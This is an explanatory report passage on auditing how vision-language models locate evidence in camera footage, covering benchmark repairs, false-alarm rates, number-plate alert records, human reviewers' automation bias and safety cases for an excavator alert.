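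Pooled benchmark scores are little help in finding the faulty step. *HumaniBench* (Raza, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) ranks 15 models on questions about news photographs, and its "understanding" category combines scores for made-up details, faithfulness to the picture and box accuracy. A small Qwen model ranks first in that category, although GPT-4o made up less and was more faithful in all three question tasks. The box task, which has only 285 items, may explain the ranking, or the ranking may contain an error. In either case, an engineer couldn't use it to tell which step to repair.

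### Too little detail

A small object may fill only a fraction of one image patch in a VLM. In *Look Before You Reason* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the model received an average of 332 patches per picture for a sample of everyday photographs. If a system shrank a 1,920 by 1,080 pixel frame to 332 patches, each patch would cover about 79 by 79 pixels of the original frame. A helmet measuring 20 by 20 pixels would fill about 6% of a patch.

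The same study includes 8,537 multiple-choice questions about single objects. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 91.2% correctly when the object filled more than 10% of the image, but 72.3% when it filled 1% or less. Coarse encoding may explain the gap, but small objects are also harder to find.

The obvious repair is to crop the region from the original frame and give it to the model as a second image. Chen and colleagues tested this by training two versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the same data. Both wrote a box before answering, but only one received the crop. The crop raised accuracy from 78.5% to 80.9% on V\*, a test about small objects in large photographs, and from 70.6% to 71.8% on HR-Bench, which uses very high-resolution images. The untrained model had scored 72.4% on V\*, so training added 6.1 points and the crop added 2.4. Comparing a trained cropping system with an untrained model therefore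 overstates the crop's effect, because the difference includes the gain from training.

Cropping can also lower accuracy. *ConFoThinking* (Wu, Xue et al., 2026) reports that a zoom tool raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on V\* from 84.3% to 86.4% but lowered it from 76.4% to 75.3% on the 4K images of HR-Bench. A crop can show the wrong worker in detail, or leave out the excavator and so hide how close it is. The system should therefore keep the whole frame as well.

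The other drawback is delay. On a data-centre processor, Qwen2.5-VL-7B took 1.9 seconds per question in Chen and colleagues' test. Thyme, a system that crops and processes images while it reasons, took 6.2 seconds, and DeepEyes, which can zoom in repeatedly, took 34.7 seconds. Someone walking at 1.4 metres per second covers almost 50 metres in that time. Such a delay may be fine for reviewing footage after a shift, but it is too long for warning a worker about a moving machine.

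### The wrong region

A crop enlarges the evidence and removes its surroundings, so a better answer could come from either change. *LOCUS* (Tao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separated the two by blacking out everything in V\* images except the relevant objects, which stayed at their original size. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy rose from 79.6% to 85.9% (from 152 to 164 of 191 questions). The objects were no sharper, so coarse encoding can't explain the errors that disappeared. Accuracy rose by 9.2 points on questions about two objects' relative positions and by 4.4 points on questions about one object's properties. The model still got 27 questions wrong, and for those the surroundings were not the only problem.

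An auditor knows where the evidence is and can black out its surroundings. An installed system lacks that information, so the model has to get better at finding the evidence. Tao and colleagues cut small objects out of photographs and trained the model to find where each came from, with a reward based mainly on the IoU. This raised accuracy on V\* to 87.4% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 79.6% to 82.7% for the newer Qwen3-VL-4B. The trained model needs no crop, so this repair adds no step when the system is in use, but it requires access to the model's weights and about 100,000 training examples.

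The trained model did better on whole pictures than the untrained one did with the surroundings blacked out. Better selection alone probably can't explain that, unless the black areas caused the untrained model to get some answers wrong. The training may also have taught the model to compare fine details.

### The right region, the wrong coordinates

In Mundra and colleagues' test of crowded images, Qwen3-VL-8B picked the right box far more often than it wrote the right coordinates, though the right box was also easier to guess. Wu and colleagues looked for the cause inside the same model, using V\* questions that it answered incorrectly and for which its box had an IoU below 0.1 with the true box. For each layer, they divided the average attention on a box by the average attention over the whole image.

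In the middle layers, the model attended more to the true box than to the box it predicted. In the last layers, which produce the coordinates, it attended more to its predicted box. Pixel Reasoner, another model that zooms in, showed the same pattern. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models find the right region but shift away from it as they output the coordinates.

This is plausible, but the attention evidence is not enough to establish it. With the zoom tool, Qwen3-VL-8B answered 86.4% of the 191 questions correctly, so the curves for that model rest on at most about 26 errors. The researchers chose cases with wrong boxes, and the layers that produced those boxes would be expected to attend to them. They also compared only two regions. A third may have received more attention than either in the middle layers, in which case the model had never located the right place.

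One repair locates the region from the model's attention instead of having the model write coordinates. The model first writes a short description of what to look for. Training concentrates its attention for that description in one layer, and a small detector turns the resulting attention map into a box. The model then answers from the crop and the whole picture. Accuracy on V\* was 92.1%, compared with 86.4% for the version that wrote coordinates. The new version had also trained on 48,640 examples with marked regions, so the way it produces the box may explain only part of the gain. Without the training that concentrates attention, the same crop-and-answer procedure scored 88.0%.

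The full procedure took 12.1 seconds per question. A faster option is to number a detector's boxes and let the model choose one, though this fails if the detector misses the worker. Before trying either, an auditor should rule out a simple conversion error.

### How many errors would correct boxes fix?

Chen and colleagues' own method, LoRe, also begins with a written box. Software finds the patches inside the box and doubles the stored values they contribute to later steps. The model then continues its answer. LoRe needs no second picture and took 2.2 seconds per question, but it requires access to the running model's memory.

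To find out how much bad boxes matter, the researchers replaced the model's boxes with reference boxes and kept everything else the same. The table gives shares of all questions.

| | V\* | HR-Bench | COCO-ObjQA (single objects) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong with the model's own box | 17.4% | 26.4% | 8.4% |
| Corrected by the reference box | 3.6% | 4.3% | 3.2% |
| Newly wrong with the reference box | 2.1% | 2.1% | 1.8% |
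| Wrong with the reference box | 15.9% | 24.2% | 7.0% |

The reference boxes corrected 20.7%, 16.3% and 38.1% of the errors respectively, but some previously correct answers became wrong. On V\*, there were about seven corrections and four new errors, a difference that could easily be chance. The COCO-ObjQA result is more reliable, with about 270 corrections and 150 new errors.

The test shows that a supplier who improves only the boxes in a system like this should expect most of the system's errors to remain. It doesn't show that location causes only a fifth of errors in general. LoRe amplifies what the model has already encoded and can't restore lost detail, so an enlarged crop of the same region might have corrected more errors. The reference boxes for V\* and HR-Bench also came from segmentation software and may be imprecise.

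Alerts about two objects are harder still, because one box around both a worker and an excavator includes everything between them. But when Chen and colleagues let the model mark two separate regions instead of one, its accuracy on V\* fell from 82.6% to 81.5%.

These gains are only comparable within a study. Without any repair, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 72.4% on V\* in Chen and colleagues' study, 76.4% in Wu and colleagues' and 79.6% in Tao and colleagues'. This seven-point spread is as large as many of the reported improvements.

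### Evidence found but not used

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, argue that models often find the evidence but fail to use it. They compared attention on image patches inside and outside evidence regions that people had marked for each question. In several model families, the deeper layers gave the evidence more attention than the rest of the picture, even when the answer was wrong.

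That result is an average, so it doesn't show in how many wrong answers the model attended to the evidence. A model could also attend to the right patches when they don't hold enough detail, for example if it had encoded a helmet as hair. The researchers note that attention may not capture everything about how a model locates evidence. Zhou's excavator study had stronger evidence of this fault in edited pictures, because a classifier could recover the worker's position from the model's activations.

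Liu and colleagues also tested a repair, using about 100 labelled examples to identify the layers whose attention best matched the marked evidence. For each new question, they darkened the parts of the picture that these layers attended to least before asking it. This raised the share of exactly correct answers by an average of 5.7 points across eight models, removing about a sixth of the errors. Merely telling the models to focus on the relevant evidence changed the scores by less than one point.

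Two details of the experiment weaken the gain as evidence for their explanation. The prompt for the darkened pictures also told the models to use only words from the picture. That could help on tests that require exact wording, and none of the listed comparisons used this instruction with an unaltered picture. For four of the eight models, including the one with the largest gain, the attention came from Qwen2.5-VL-7B because extracting their own took too much memory. A gain from another model's attention doesn't show that the answering model had found the evidence.

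Borrowed attention is useful to operators of closed commercial models. They can't read the model's own attention, but could take the map from an open model, use it to darken the picture, and send that picture to the commercial model.

### Rewarding dependence during training

Darkening the picture leaves the model itself unchanged. *Evidence-RL* (2026) instead builds a masking test into training. The model writes several answers to each question. For each answer, software replaces the patches of a relevant object with the average of their neighbours and measures the drop *s* in the answer's log-probability. It does the same for other regions of equal size, whose drops have a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. The evidence margin is

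m = tanh((s − μ)/σ).

The full formula adds a tiny constant to σ to avoid dividing by zero. The reward for a correct answer is multiplied by ½(1 + tanh(m/0.2)), where m is the margin. If hiding the object has the same effect as hiding another region, m is 0 and the reward is halved. A margin of 0.3 leaves 95% of the reward, and a margin of −0.3 leaves 5%. A small extra term also favours a higher margin when the answer is wrong.

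Average accuracy on nine general benchmarks rose by 4.6 points for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, 5.9 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 1.3 for Qwen3-VL-8B and 11.3 for Qwen3.5-9B. The largest gain is doubtful. On one benchmark, the untrained Qwen3.5-9B scored 46.44%, exactly the same as the much older Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which could be a copying error. On another, it scored 47.2%, far below the older model's 68.6%. The 1.3-point gain, for a model that already did well, may better indicate what a buyer should expect.

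The method did better than ordinary training. When the researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on the same data but rewarded only correct answers, its average score fell by 1.2 points. But its score on a test of college-level questions fell from 66.2% to 36.0%, so the ordinary training seems to have damaged the model in ways that have little to do with grounding.

Training can't favour one answer over another if both earn the same reward. In one check, the reward differed between sampled answers in 99.5% of the groups for counting questions but in only 21.1% for questions about whether something is present. This is a concern for monitoring because many alerts answer this kind of yes-or-no question.

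The method doesn't slow the model down in use, but it requires access to the model's weights and a set of training images with labelled objects. An auditor should repeat the masking test afterwards with a different kind of mask, because the model may have adapted to the kind used in training.

The training had a side effect that would be useful when a camera fails. When shown a blank picture and asked for the mass of a cement truck, the trained model replied that it couldn't tell from the image. The untrained model chose 20 tons, which the benchmark marked as correct.

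### Leaving the decision to a fixed rule

None of these gains was measured on footage from shops, factories or building sites. Liu and colleagues tested their repair on questions about text in documents, receipts and photographs, and the other repairs were tested on general benchmarks. The closest result is from Tao and colleagues, whose training raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score from 58.8% to 62.7% on MME-RealWorld, which includes some monitoring questions among many others. Zhou tested a correction on building-site pictures, but it relied on a probe that performed close to chance on unedited photographs.

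Detectors with fixed rules have more of a track record with real cameras. In the French Olympics trial, for example, software was fairly good at detecting people who entered closed areas.

A rule that raises an alarm only when the worker's measured distance from the excavator is below a threshold can't raise one just because both are in the picture.

To measure that distance, however, software has to convert the detector's boxes into positions on the ground, which introduces errors. If a level camera is h metres above flat ground and has a focal length of f pixels, a point on the ground that appears y pixels below the horizon is fh/y metres away. With a height of 6 metres and a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a worker whose feet appear 200 pixels below the horizon is 30 metres away, and a 5-pixel error shifts the estimate by less than a metre. If the feet appear 100 pixels below the horizon,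 the worker is 60 metres away and the same error shifts the estimate by about 3 metres.

Hidden feet cause a different problem. If rubble hides the lowest half metre of the worker 30 metres away, the bottom of the box is too high and the software places him almost 33 metres away. If the excavator is between him and the camera, the rule will overestimate the gap between them. The site therefore needs either a second camera or a margin in the threshold, which will cause some false alarms.

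A rule also depends completely on the detector. If the detector misses a crouching worker, there is no distance to compare, so no alarm sounds and nothing alerts the supervisor to the miss. A rule doesn't help much with theft or fighting either, because nobody can define them by position alone.

The excavator and robot studies tested VLMs but didn't run a detector and a rule on the same scenes, so they don't show how much an operator would gain by switching. A site could find out by filming workers at measured distances from a parked excavator, some partly hidden, and running both systems on the footage.

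## What do test results say about alarms in daily use, and do human checks catch the errors?

A system that makes a mistake on one clip in a thousand can still raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a town has 50 cameras, and its software checks the footage in consecutive ten-second clips. Each camera produces 8,640 clips a day, for a total of 432,000. If five of them show a real event and the software catches 80% of those, it raises 4 true alarms. If it also raises an alarm for 0.1% of the uneventful clips, it adds about 432 false ones. Only 4 of the 436 alarms are then real, a precision of 0.9%.

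In a test with 1,000 eventful and 1,000 uneventful clips, the same software would raise 800 true alarms and one false alarm, a precision of 99.9%.

For half of the town's alarms to be real, the software could raise a false alarm on only one in 108,000 uneventful clips. Models in this field have far higher false alarm rates. The most selective model in the VESSI study wrongly flagged 6.44% of uneventful frames. At that rate, the town would get almost 28,000 false alarms a day.

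One remedy is to raise an alarm only if two clips in a row look suspicious. This would leave less than one false alarm a day if errors in successive clips were independent, but they aren't, because a coat on a fence that looks like a climber is still there ten seconds later. The rule would also miss any event that fits into a single clip, as many thefts do.

### What a test sample can support

A false alarm rate of 0.1% is hard to establish. If a system raises one false alarm on 1,000 independent uneventful clips, the 95% interval for its true rate runs from about 0.0025% to 0.56%. For the town, that means between 11 and 2,400 false alarms a day.

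Even if a system makes no mistakes on *n* independent test images, its true failure rate could be as high as about 3/*n* at 95% confidence. This limit is the value of *p* that solves (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. For 300 images, it is about 1%.

Images from the same camera aren't independent, though, because they share an angle, a background and often the same lighting. The intra-camera correlation, ρ, measures how much more alike the results are within a camera than between cameras, on a scale where 0 means no more alike and 1 means identical. With *m* images from each camera, *n* images count as only

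*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Suppose the 300 images come from ten cameras, 30 from each, and ρ is 0.2. The divisor is 1 + 29 × 0.2 = 6.8, so the images count as about 44, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 1% to almost 7%.

Collecting more images from the same ten cameras would hardly help. Even 1,000 from each would count as only about 50 in total, which gives a limit of about 6%. If the original 300 images came from 30 cameras instead, ten from each, they would count as 107 and the limit would fall to about 3%. An auditor with a fixed budget should therefore add cameras before collecting more images per camera.

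The weak point of this calculation is ρ, which the auditor can't estimate from a test without failures because there are no errors to compare within and between cameras. The auditor can take a value from an earlier test that did produce errors, or report the limit for several values of ρ. In the worst case, where a camera either always fails or never does, ten cameras count as ten images and the limit is 26%. All of these limits also assume that the auditor chose the cameras at random from those the system will use, so they don't hold if the vendor picked the cameras.

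### What happened to number-plate alerts in three cities

Police forces have published unusually full records of what happens to alerts from number-plate cameras. The software reads each passing plate and raises an alert if it matches a "hot list" of plates that police are looking for. The records show how a system that searches a huge stream for rare matches behaves in daily use. They can't show how often a helmet or theft monitor would be wrong, because the errors come from misread characters and faulty lists rather than poor visual grounding.

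The Roseville Police Department in California reviewed 1,427 alerts from 2023 and 2024 about stolen or felony vehicles. It found that the software had misread the plate in 1,011 of them, or 71%, according to Carscoops' *This City’s AI License Plate Cameras Were Wrong 7 Out Of 10*. Jalopnik's *Flock Cameras In This California Town Are Only Getting License Plates Right* reports that the supplier, Flock Safety, has at various times claimed 93% to 99% accuracy.

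Both figures could be true, because the 71% is a share of alerts, not of all scans. Suppose cameras scan a million plates, of which 100 are on the hot list, and the software misreads 1% of them. It will recognise about 99 of the wanted plates. If one in 40 of its 10,000 misreadings matches a plate on the list, it will also raise 250 false alerts. About 72% of the alerts will then be wrong, even though the software read 99% of the plates correctly. These numbers are invented, because Roseville did not publish its number of scans. The 71% also does not measure misses, and Jalopnik reports that the cameras failed to alert police to some wanted vehicles.

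False alerts can also repeatedly affect the same people. Sims reports in *One California town found Flock's license plate cameras were wrong 71%* that the cameras misread one driver's plate at least six times, each time mistaking a 9 for an 8. The 1,011 misreadings therefore involved fewer than 1,011 cars.

Some false alarms result from a design choice. According to an explanation quoted in Schneier on Security's *On Flock License Plate Tracking Cameras* (2026), the system flags "34 10 DTM" as a match for "34 DTM" because police sometimes have only part of a plate and want alerts for partial matches. This raises recall but lowers precision, and officers have to work out which alerts are correct.

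In Roseville, human checks seem to have caught the errors. The department says that none of the misreadings led to a stop or an arrest. A dispatcher first compares the photograph with the hot list and asks the agency that listed the car whether it is still wanted. An officer who finds the car then has to read the actual plate and confirm the number with the dispatcher. This procedure is strong because it relies on evidence from outside the alert, namely the plate on the road and the current record. However, the department itself reported the figure of zero, and Sims notes that California doesn't require officers to verify alerts this way.

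Human checks have failed elsewhere. In a case listed by the Institute for Justice (2026), an American legal advocacy group, police in Plymouth, Minnesota, tracked a motoring journalist for days and then detained him and his wife in a car park. The group blames a misread plate. 404 Media's *LAPD Regularly Pulled Over Innocent People* describes what appears to be the same case but blames a police department in California for listing the plate as stolen. The difference matters because a careful look at the plate would catch a misreading but not a wrong entry.

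The best evidence on wrong entries comes from the LAPD Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Department's ALPR System and Use in the Field* (2026), which examined alerts from cameras inside police cars in August and September 2025. In 161 cases, officers confirmed that the software had read the plate correctly, but the car was not stolen. In comparison, 337 alerts led to the recovery of a stolen vehicle, so there was about one such error for every two recoveries.

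The Inspector General gives late updates to the hot list as an example of the cause, since a plate can stay on the list after police have recovered the car. In its response to the report, quoted by 404 Media, the LAPD said such cases generally result from late updates outside its control. Sims calls outdated or inaccurate data a primary cause. Nobody has published a figure for how many of the 161 cases had this cause. The Inspector General counted alerts and did not establish how many ended in a stop, although both outlets write that police pulled over 161 people.

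The same records show why precision is hard to calculate from an alert log. The 50,183 alerts came from only 5,911 plates, partly because several police cars at one scene each scanned the same plate. If an officer doesn't enter an outcome, the software records "no action taken", so the log doesn't distinguish alerts that officers dismissed from those they never dealt with. The outcome categories also overlap, since their counts add up to more than 5,911. The Inspector General warns that the data are incomplete and inaccurate. To find out how many alarms are false, an operator needs reviewers to record an outcome for every alarm, with "not reviewed" as a separate choice.

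In Oakland, the volume of alerts was itself the problem. The police report in the Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's *Privacy Advisory Commission Meeting Agenda* (2026) lists 638,747,333 plate reads and 1,099,837 alerts for 2025. About one read in 580 caused an alert, which works out to about 3,000 alerts a day. Spending one minute on each would take 50 hours a day, or more than six eight-hour shifts.

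Oakland's police have dealt with this by leaving alerts for stolen plates and stolen vehicles, which made up 59% of all alerts, switched off because they don't have the staff to respond. Alerts about felony vehicles, which officers do follow up, came to about ten a day. (The report prints a much higher number for 2025, but its totals imply that it swapped the years.) The report doesn't give the number of false alerts, so false alarms may be only part of the burden. But the effect on stolen cars is the same as if the system had missed them all, whatever its recall in tests.

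### What a reviewer would have to achieve

In the town with 50 cameras, a reviewer gets 436 alarms a day, or one every 3.3 minutes, and 432 of them are false. Reviewing them at 30 seconds each takes 3.6 hours. If the reviewer recognises all four real events but wrongly confirms 5% of the false alarms, police will respond to about 26 alarms a day, of which 22 are false. For most confirmed alarms to be real, the reviewer must wrongly confirm fewer than 1% of the false alarms.

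A reviewer who rejects every alarm without looking would be right 99% of the time, so the operator has to measure separately how many false alarms a reviewer rejects and how many real ones they confirm. With only four real events a day, the operator could take months to notice that a tired reviewer has begun to dismiss them. The operator would find out much sooner by mixing clips with known answers into the queue.

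Correctly rejecting an alert doesn't help if the rejection doesn't reach the person who acts on the alert, as in Baltimore County. At Sainsbury's, reviewing the alert couldn't have prevented the mistake if staff simply approached the wrong customer.

### Do boxes and heatmaps help people reject false alarms?

A box around the evidence could show a reviewer where to look, but it could also lead the reviewer to believe something is there when it isn't. Researchers have mostly studied this with medical images, and none of the studies below tested camera operators.

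*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested four kinds of visual explanation with nearly 1,000 people. Participants found 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. In another task, they saw four predictions for the same picture, each with its explanation but without the name of the predicted category. They picked the correct prediction only about 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. They still preferred a model with explanations, and would switch to one without them only if it were 6.2% to 10.9% more accurate. A buyer who asks operators whether they like the heatmaps will therefore learn little about whether the heatmaps help.

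*Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* (Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues, 2026) tested the kind of display a monitoring system would use. Three radiologists looked for nodules or masses in 180 chest X-rays, once with boxes on the images and once without. The researchers told the radiologists that the boxes came from an AI with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity, but had placed the boxes themselves to match those figures. The table combines the three radiologists' results, calculated from the published percentages.

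| X-rays | Correct without boxes | Correct with boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Lesion, with a box on it (96) | 72% | 89% |
| Lesion, with no box on it (24) | 57% | 44% |
| No lesion, but a false box (12) | 86% | 64% |
| No lesion and no box (48) | 85% | 86% |

Correct boxes helped all three radiologists, and false boxes on clear X-rays misled all three, though there were only 12 such images. The drop for lesions without a box came entirely from one radiologist, who found 16 of the 24 unaided but only 2 when other findings in the set had boxes. The other two did slightly better with boxes in the set than unaided. With only three readers, the averages are weak evidence about radiologists in general. Everyone also saw the boxes in the first session, so familiarity with the images may have raised the later scores without boxes.

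Overall, the boxes raised accuracy from 74% to 81%, but four fifths of the X-rays with boxes had one in the right place. In the town with 50 cameras, more than 99% of alarms are false, so the harm from false boxes could easily outweigh the benefit from correct ones. Reviewers might also soon stop believing the boxes, which would protect them from false alarms but make them miss the real ones.

The boxes did not save time either. The radiologists looked at the lesion 1.3 seconds sooner when it had a box, but spent 4.9 seconds longer on the whole image. The extra time may be worthwhile, since they also looked at more of the lungs. Operators should measure whether boxes speed up review before they plan staffing on that assumption.

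Experience may make people less likely to accept false marks, but the evidence conflicts. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers judged 20 brain scans with and without AI marks. When the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 23% of readings, down from 63%. The share fell from 60% to 47% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% for very experienced ones.

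The review *Augmentation or erosion* describes a less reassuring experiment, in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggested diagnostic categories. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust. Very experienced readers rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figures were 80% and 20%. The suggestions were diagnoses rather than bounding boxes, and these figures don't show how the readers would have done unaided. Still, a shop or building site can't rely on experience alone to catch errors, particularly as few of its reviewers will have training comparable to a radiologist's.

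Heatmaps also don't reliably help people catch an AI's errors. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025), 94 radiographers and students judged X-rays of arms and hands, then saw a heatmap, and then the AI's verdict. The study deliberately used a poor AI, which was correct on only 12 of the 21 examinations. Its feedback improved accuracy except when the AI was wrong and, among students, when the X-ray showed a pathology. *Engaging with AI* (2025) also found that visual explanations were not enough to help people identify wrong advice.

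The strongest contrary evidence comes from *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration (2024)*, in which workers at an electronics factory made 9,600 judgements about whether products had defects. Workers who saw heatmaps had a median error rate one fifth that of workers who saw only the AI's verdict. In *Towards Self-Explainable Document Visual Question Answering with Chain-of-Explanation Predictions (2026)*, people who saw boxes around the evidence in documents could reliably tell correct answers from wrong ones.

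A plausible explanation for the conflict is that these two tasks let people check the claim by looking at the marked region. A factory worker who knows the product can see whether there is a scratch under the heatmap, and anyone can read a date inside a box. A faint shadow on an X-ray is less conclusive, and HIVE's participants were mostly judging birds they didn't know. If this is right, a box should help a supervisor reject a false helmet alarm, because the supervisor can see whether the head is bare. It should help much less with an alleged theft, where the box shows a hand near a pocket and the reviewer has to guess whether the person took anything. It can't help if it marks the wrong place, as nearly all of Claude's boxes did in the RAPTOR+ study of referral forms.

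The order in which a reviewer sees the evidence and the model's answer may matter as much as the box. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks (2026)* examined 122 questions on which a model had low confidence. Showing people the model's two most likely answers helped when the model was right but brought no meaningful gain when it was wrong. This imbalance did not appear when people answered smaller parts of the question without seeing the model's answers. A monitoring system could similarly show the reviewer the marked frame and ask "What is on this person's head?" before revealing that the alarm was for a missing helmet. The study didn't involve cameras, so an operator would have to test both orders on alarms with known answers.

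### After a camera moves or a model changes

A test result applies to the installation tested. Carscoops reports that Flock attributes Roseville's misreadings to older hardware and to rear-facing cameras mounted higher and farther from traffic than the company usually recommends. If that is right, the police would have learned little about their own cameras from a test at a standard installation. According to Sims, the police had asked for rear views to avoid recording drivers' faces, so this is another case where a privacy measure may have reduced accuracy.

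After someone moves a camera, the auditor needs footage from the new position because the old test images show a view that no longer exists. In a test of a single camera, images from the same day tend to resemble each other, so the calculation above uses days instead of cameras. For example, three hundred images from one sunny afternoon are close to a single observation of how weather affects the system.

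After a model update, the auditor can compare both versions clip by clip on the same stored footage. Suppose the old version gets 60 of 1,000 independent clips wrong and the new one 50. If the update fixed ten errors and caused none, the improvement is very unlikely to be chance. If it fixed 40 and caused 30, the improvement could easily be chance, because the difference of ten is only about 1.2 times its standard error (√70, or 8.4). The 30 new errors are also worth checking, because they could all be missed bare heads on one camera. The supplier shouldn't have access to these clips, because it may tune the model to them.

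The same applies to changes that look minor, such as rewording the question or changing the alarm threshold or image size. Some systems, like the adaptive shoplifting detectors, retrain themselves once or twice a day, so nobody can review each version by hand. Software would have to run the stored test and keep the previous version if the new one does worse.

Between tests, tracking the number of alarms per camera per day is an easy way to spot possible problems. A sudden jump may mean that a branch has grown into the view. A sudden drop is more dangerous, even though it is easier to welcome, because the lens may be dirty or the update may have made the model miss events. To check, someone can walk past the camera without a helmet, with the machines switched off and at a time the reviewer doesn't know, and see whether the alert arrives.

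## What does a grounding audit add to a safety case, and what do laws and standards ask for?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated place. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026), and other industries, including car making and healthcare, have since adopted it. Engineers start with one broad claim, divide it into smaller, testable claims, and explain why the evidence supports each one.

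A safety case can easily leave out the explanation of why its evidence supports a claim. Suppose a supplier claims that a helmet alert depends on the worker's head and cites a net dependence of 0.45. That figure supports the claim only if the control region was suitable and the test images resemble those from the site. Feakins and colleagues criticise an AI system's published safety case for placing evidence directly under a claim, with no argument to connect them.

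A grounding audit provides evidence for some of the smaller claims that make up a safety case. A good result removes only one reason to doubt the case, although a bad result can be enough to defeat it entirely.

### A safety case for the excavator alert

Suppose a building site has one excavator and four fixed cameras. The alert "worker without a helmet near the excavator" goes to a supervisor, who can radio the driver to stop. The site keeps its existing barriers. The safety case's top claim could be that, in daylight and with these four cameras, the alert lets the supervisor stop the machine in time often enough to justify relying on it as an extra precaution.

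The alert described in this claim ignores workers who wear helmets. An excavator can kill them too, so the site needs another safeguard for them.

The top claim rests on five others:

| Claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Detection: the system catches most real events and raises few false alarms | Recall and precision on footage from the site's own cameras | No distant workers or safe scenes with an excavator in the test |
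| Location: the alert marks the right worker and machine | Grounded accuracy, reported separately for near and distant workers | Boxes that often mark someone else |
| Dependence: the alert follows the bare head and the distance | Masking and editing tests with controls | Alerts that continue when the worker puts on a helmet or moves away |
| Human response: the supervisor acts in time | Timed, unannounced drills with the excavator switched off | Alerts that arrive too late or that nobody reads |
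| Change control: the evidence still applies to the installed system | A log of updates and camera positions, with repeat tests | An update or a moved camera that nobody recorded |

The case fails if any one of these claims fails badly enough. For example, a worker who walks at 1.4 metres per second covers the last 10 metres to the machine in about 7 seconds. Suppose the system takes up to one second to capture a frame and two to analyse it, the supervisor takes four to check the alert, and the driver takes three to hear the radio and stop. The total is as much as 10 seconds, so the machine stops too late even if the model makes no mistakes.

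Suppose instead that the cameras cover a wider area, which gives the supervisor more time to respond. Workers without helmets approach the excavator 100 times, the system catches 85 of these cases, and the supervisor stops the machine in time after 60% of the alerts, or 51 times. If better grounding raised the number of alerts to 95, the supervisor would stop it in time 57 times. Responding in time to 90% of the original 85 alerts would raise the total to about 77. On a site like this, the manager should improve the response before paying for a better model.

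### What the audit supports and what it leaves untouched

A grounding audit directly tests the claims about location and dependence. It also helps with detection, because it can reveal a shortcut that ordinary test footage doesn't expose. But good grounding doesn't establish that the system will work as well at the next site, since the evidence linking grounding to performance at new sites is weak.

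Zhou's excavator study shows how an audit can defeat a safety case. Qwen caught most of the hazards, which might satisfy a buyer who looked only at recall, but it also flagged most of the scenes where the worker was far from the machine. The claim about dependence therefore fails, and a site manager can't expect the alert to distinguish dangerous scenes from safe ones.

Other parts of a safety case need different evidence:

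- **Hazards outside the camera's view.** If a worker crouches behind the excavator where no camera can see him, there is no evidence region to test. The site needs a survey of its blind spots, which it has to repeat whenever the machine or the spoil heaps move.
- **Wrong watchlists.** The shop in Cardiff that barred a paying customer had a faulty record. An audit of the images could have found every face and box correct.
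- **Unlawful use.** A camera in a changing room could locate everything perfectly and still be illegal.

### How to state what an audit tested

An audit result means little without a description of the test. Suppose a monitor marks the right worker in 95% of frames when the worker is close to the camera and 60% when the worker is far away. The same monitor would score 88% on a test where 80% of the frames show close workers, but 67% on a test where only 20% do.

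*A Framework for Auditing Grounding Claims* (Quigley and Maynard, 2026) proposes a way to make such differences visible. The framework, which first appeared in December 2025, applies beyond cameras. It concerns how any symbol, such as the word "cat", comes to be about something, and how an auditor can test a claim that it is. For each result, the auditor has to name the context, the kind of meaning, the reference population and the threat model, which is the set of disturbances, or perturbations, that the system should withstand. The auditor also has to declare the correct answers, the measure of error and the pass mark.

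For the excavator alert, the declaration could look like this:

| What the auditor declares | Example |
|---|---|
| Context | This site, its four cameras, daylight, and the exact question the system uses |
| Kind of meaning | Reference to visible objects and their positions |
| Threat model | Rain, dust on the lens, and a camera that tilts by up to two degrees |
| Reference population | Frames from 30 randomly chosen working days, including frames with nobody near the machine |
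| Correct answers | Heads and machines marked by two people, and distances measured on the ground |
| Measure of error | 1 − IoU for the machine, and whether a point falls on the head |
| Pass mark | An error of at most 0.5 for the machine and a point on the right head, in at least 95% of frames with a violation |

Quigley and Maynard suggest 1 − IoU as one measure for visual content. It is 0 for a perfect box and 1 for a box that misses completely.

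The threat model needs care because a disturbance should leave the correct answer unchanged. Rain doesn't change whether a worker is wearing a helmet, so a missing-helmet alert should continue. An edit that adds a helmet does change the correct answer, so the auditor has to change the expected answer too. Counting every changed answer as a lack of robustness would penalise the system for responding correctly.

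Testing a system on a sample of disturbances can also make it look more robust than it is. In one of Quigley and Maynard's examples, a simulated agent moves around a grid in response to two-word commands. Small random changes to its internal state shifted its interpretation by 0.095 on average, but the worst possible change of the same size shifted it by 0.840. Similarly, an auditor who tries 20 camera tilts may not have found the worst one.

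For monitoring, the most useful part of the framework is its test of how a system combines meanings. The agent interpreted "red" (a landmark) and "west" (a direction) accurately, but failed the command "red west", which it had not seen in training. Adding its interpretations of the two words would have taken it close enough to the target, so the error arose when it combined them.

An auditor can test the excavator alert in a similar way. The model first draws boxes around the worker and the machine, and software uses the boxes to calculate the distance between them on the ground. If the boxes are right and the distance is 40 metres, but the model still reports danger, it isn't combining the two locations in the way the alert requires. If the boxes are wrong, the auditor should examine the location step first.

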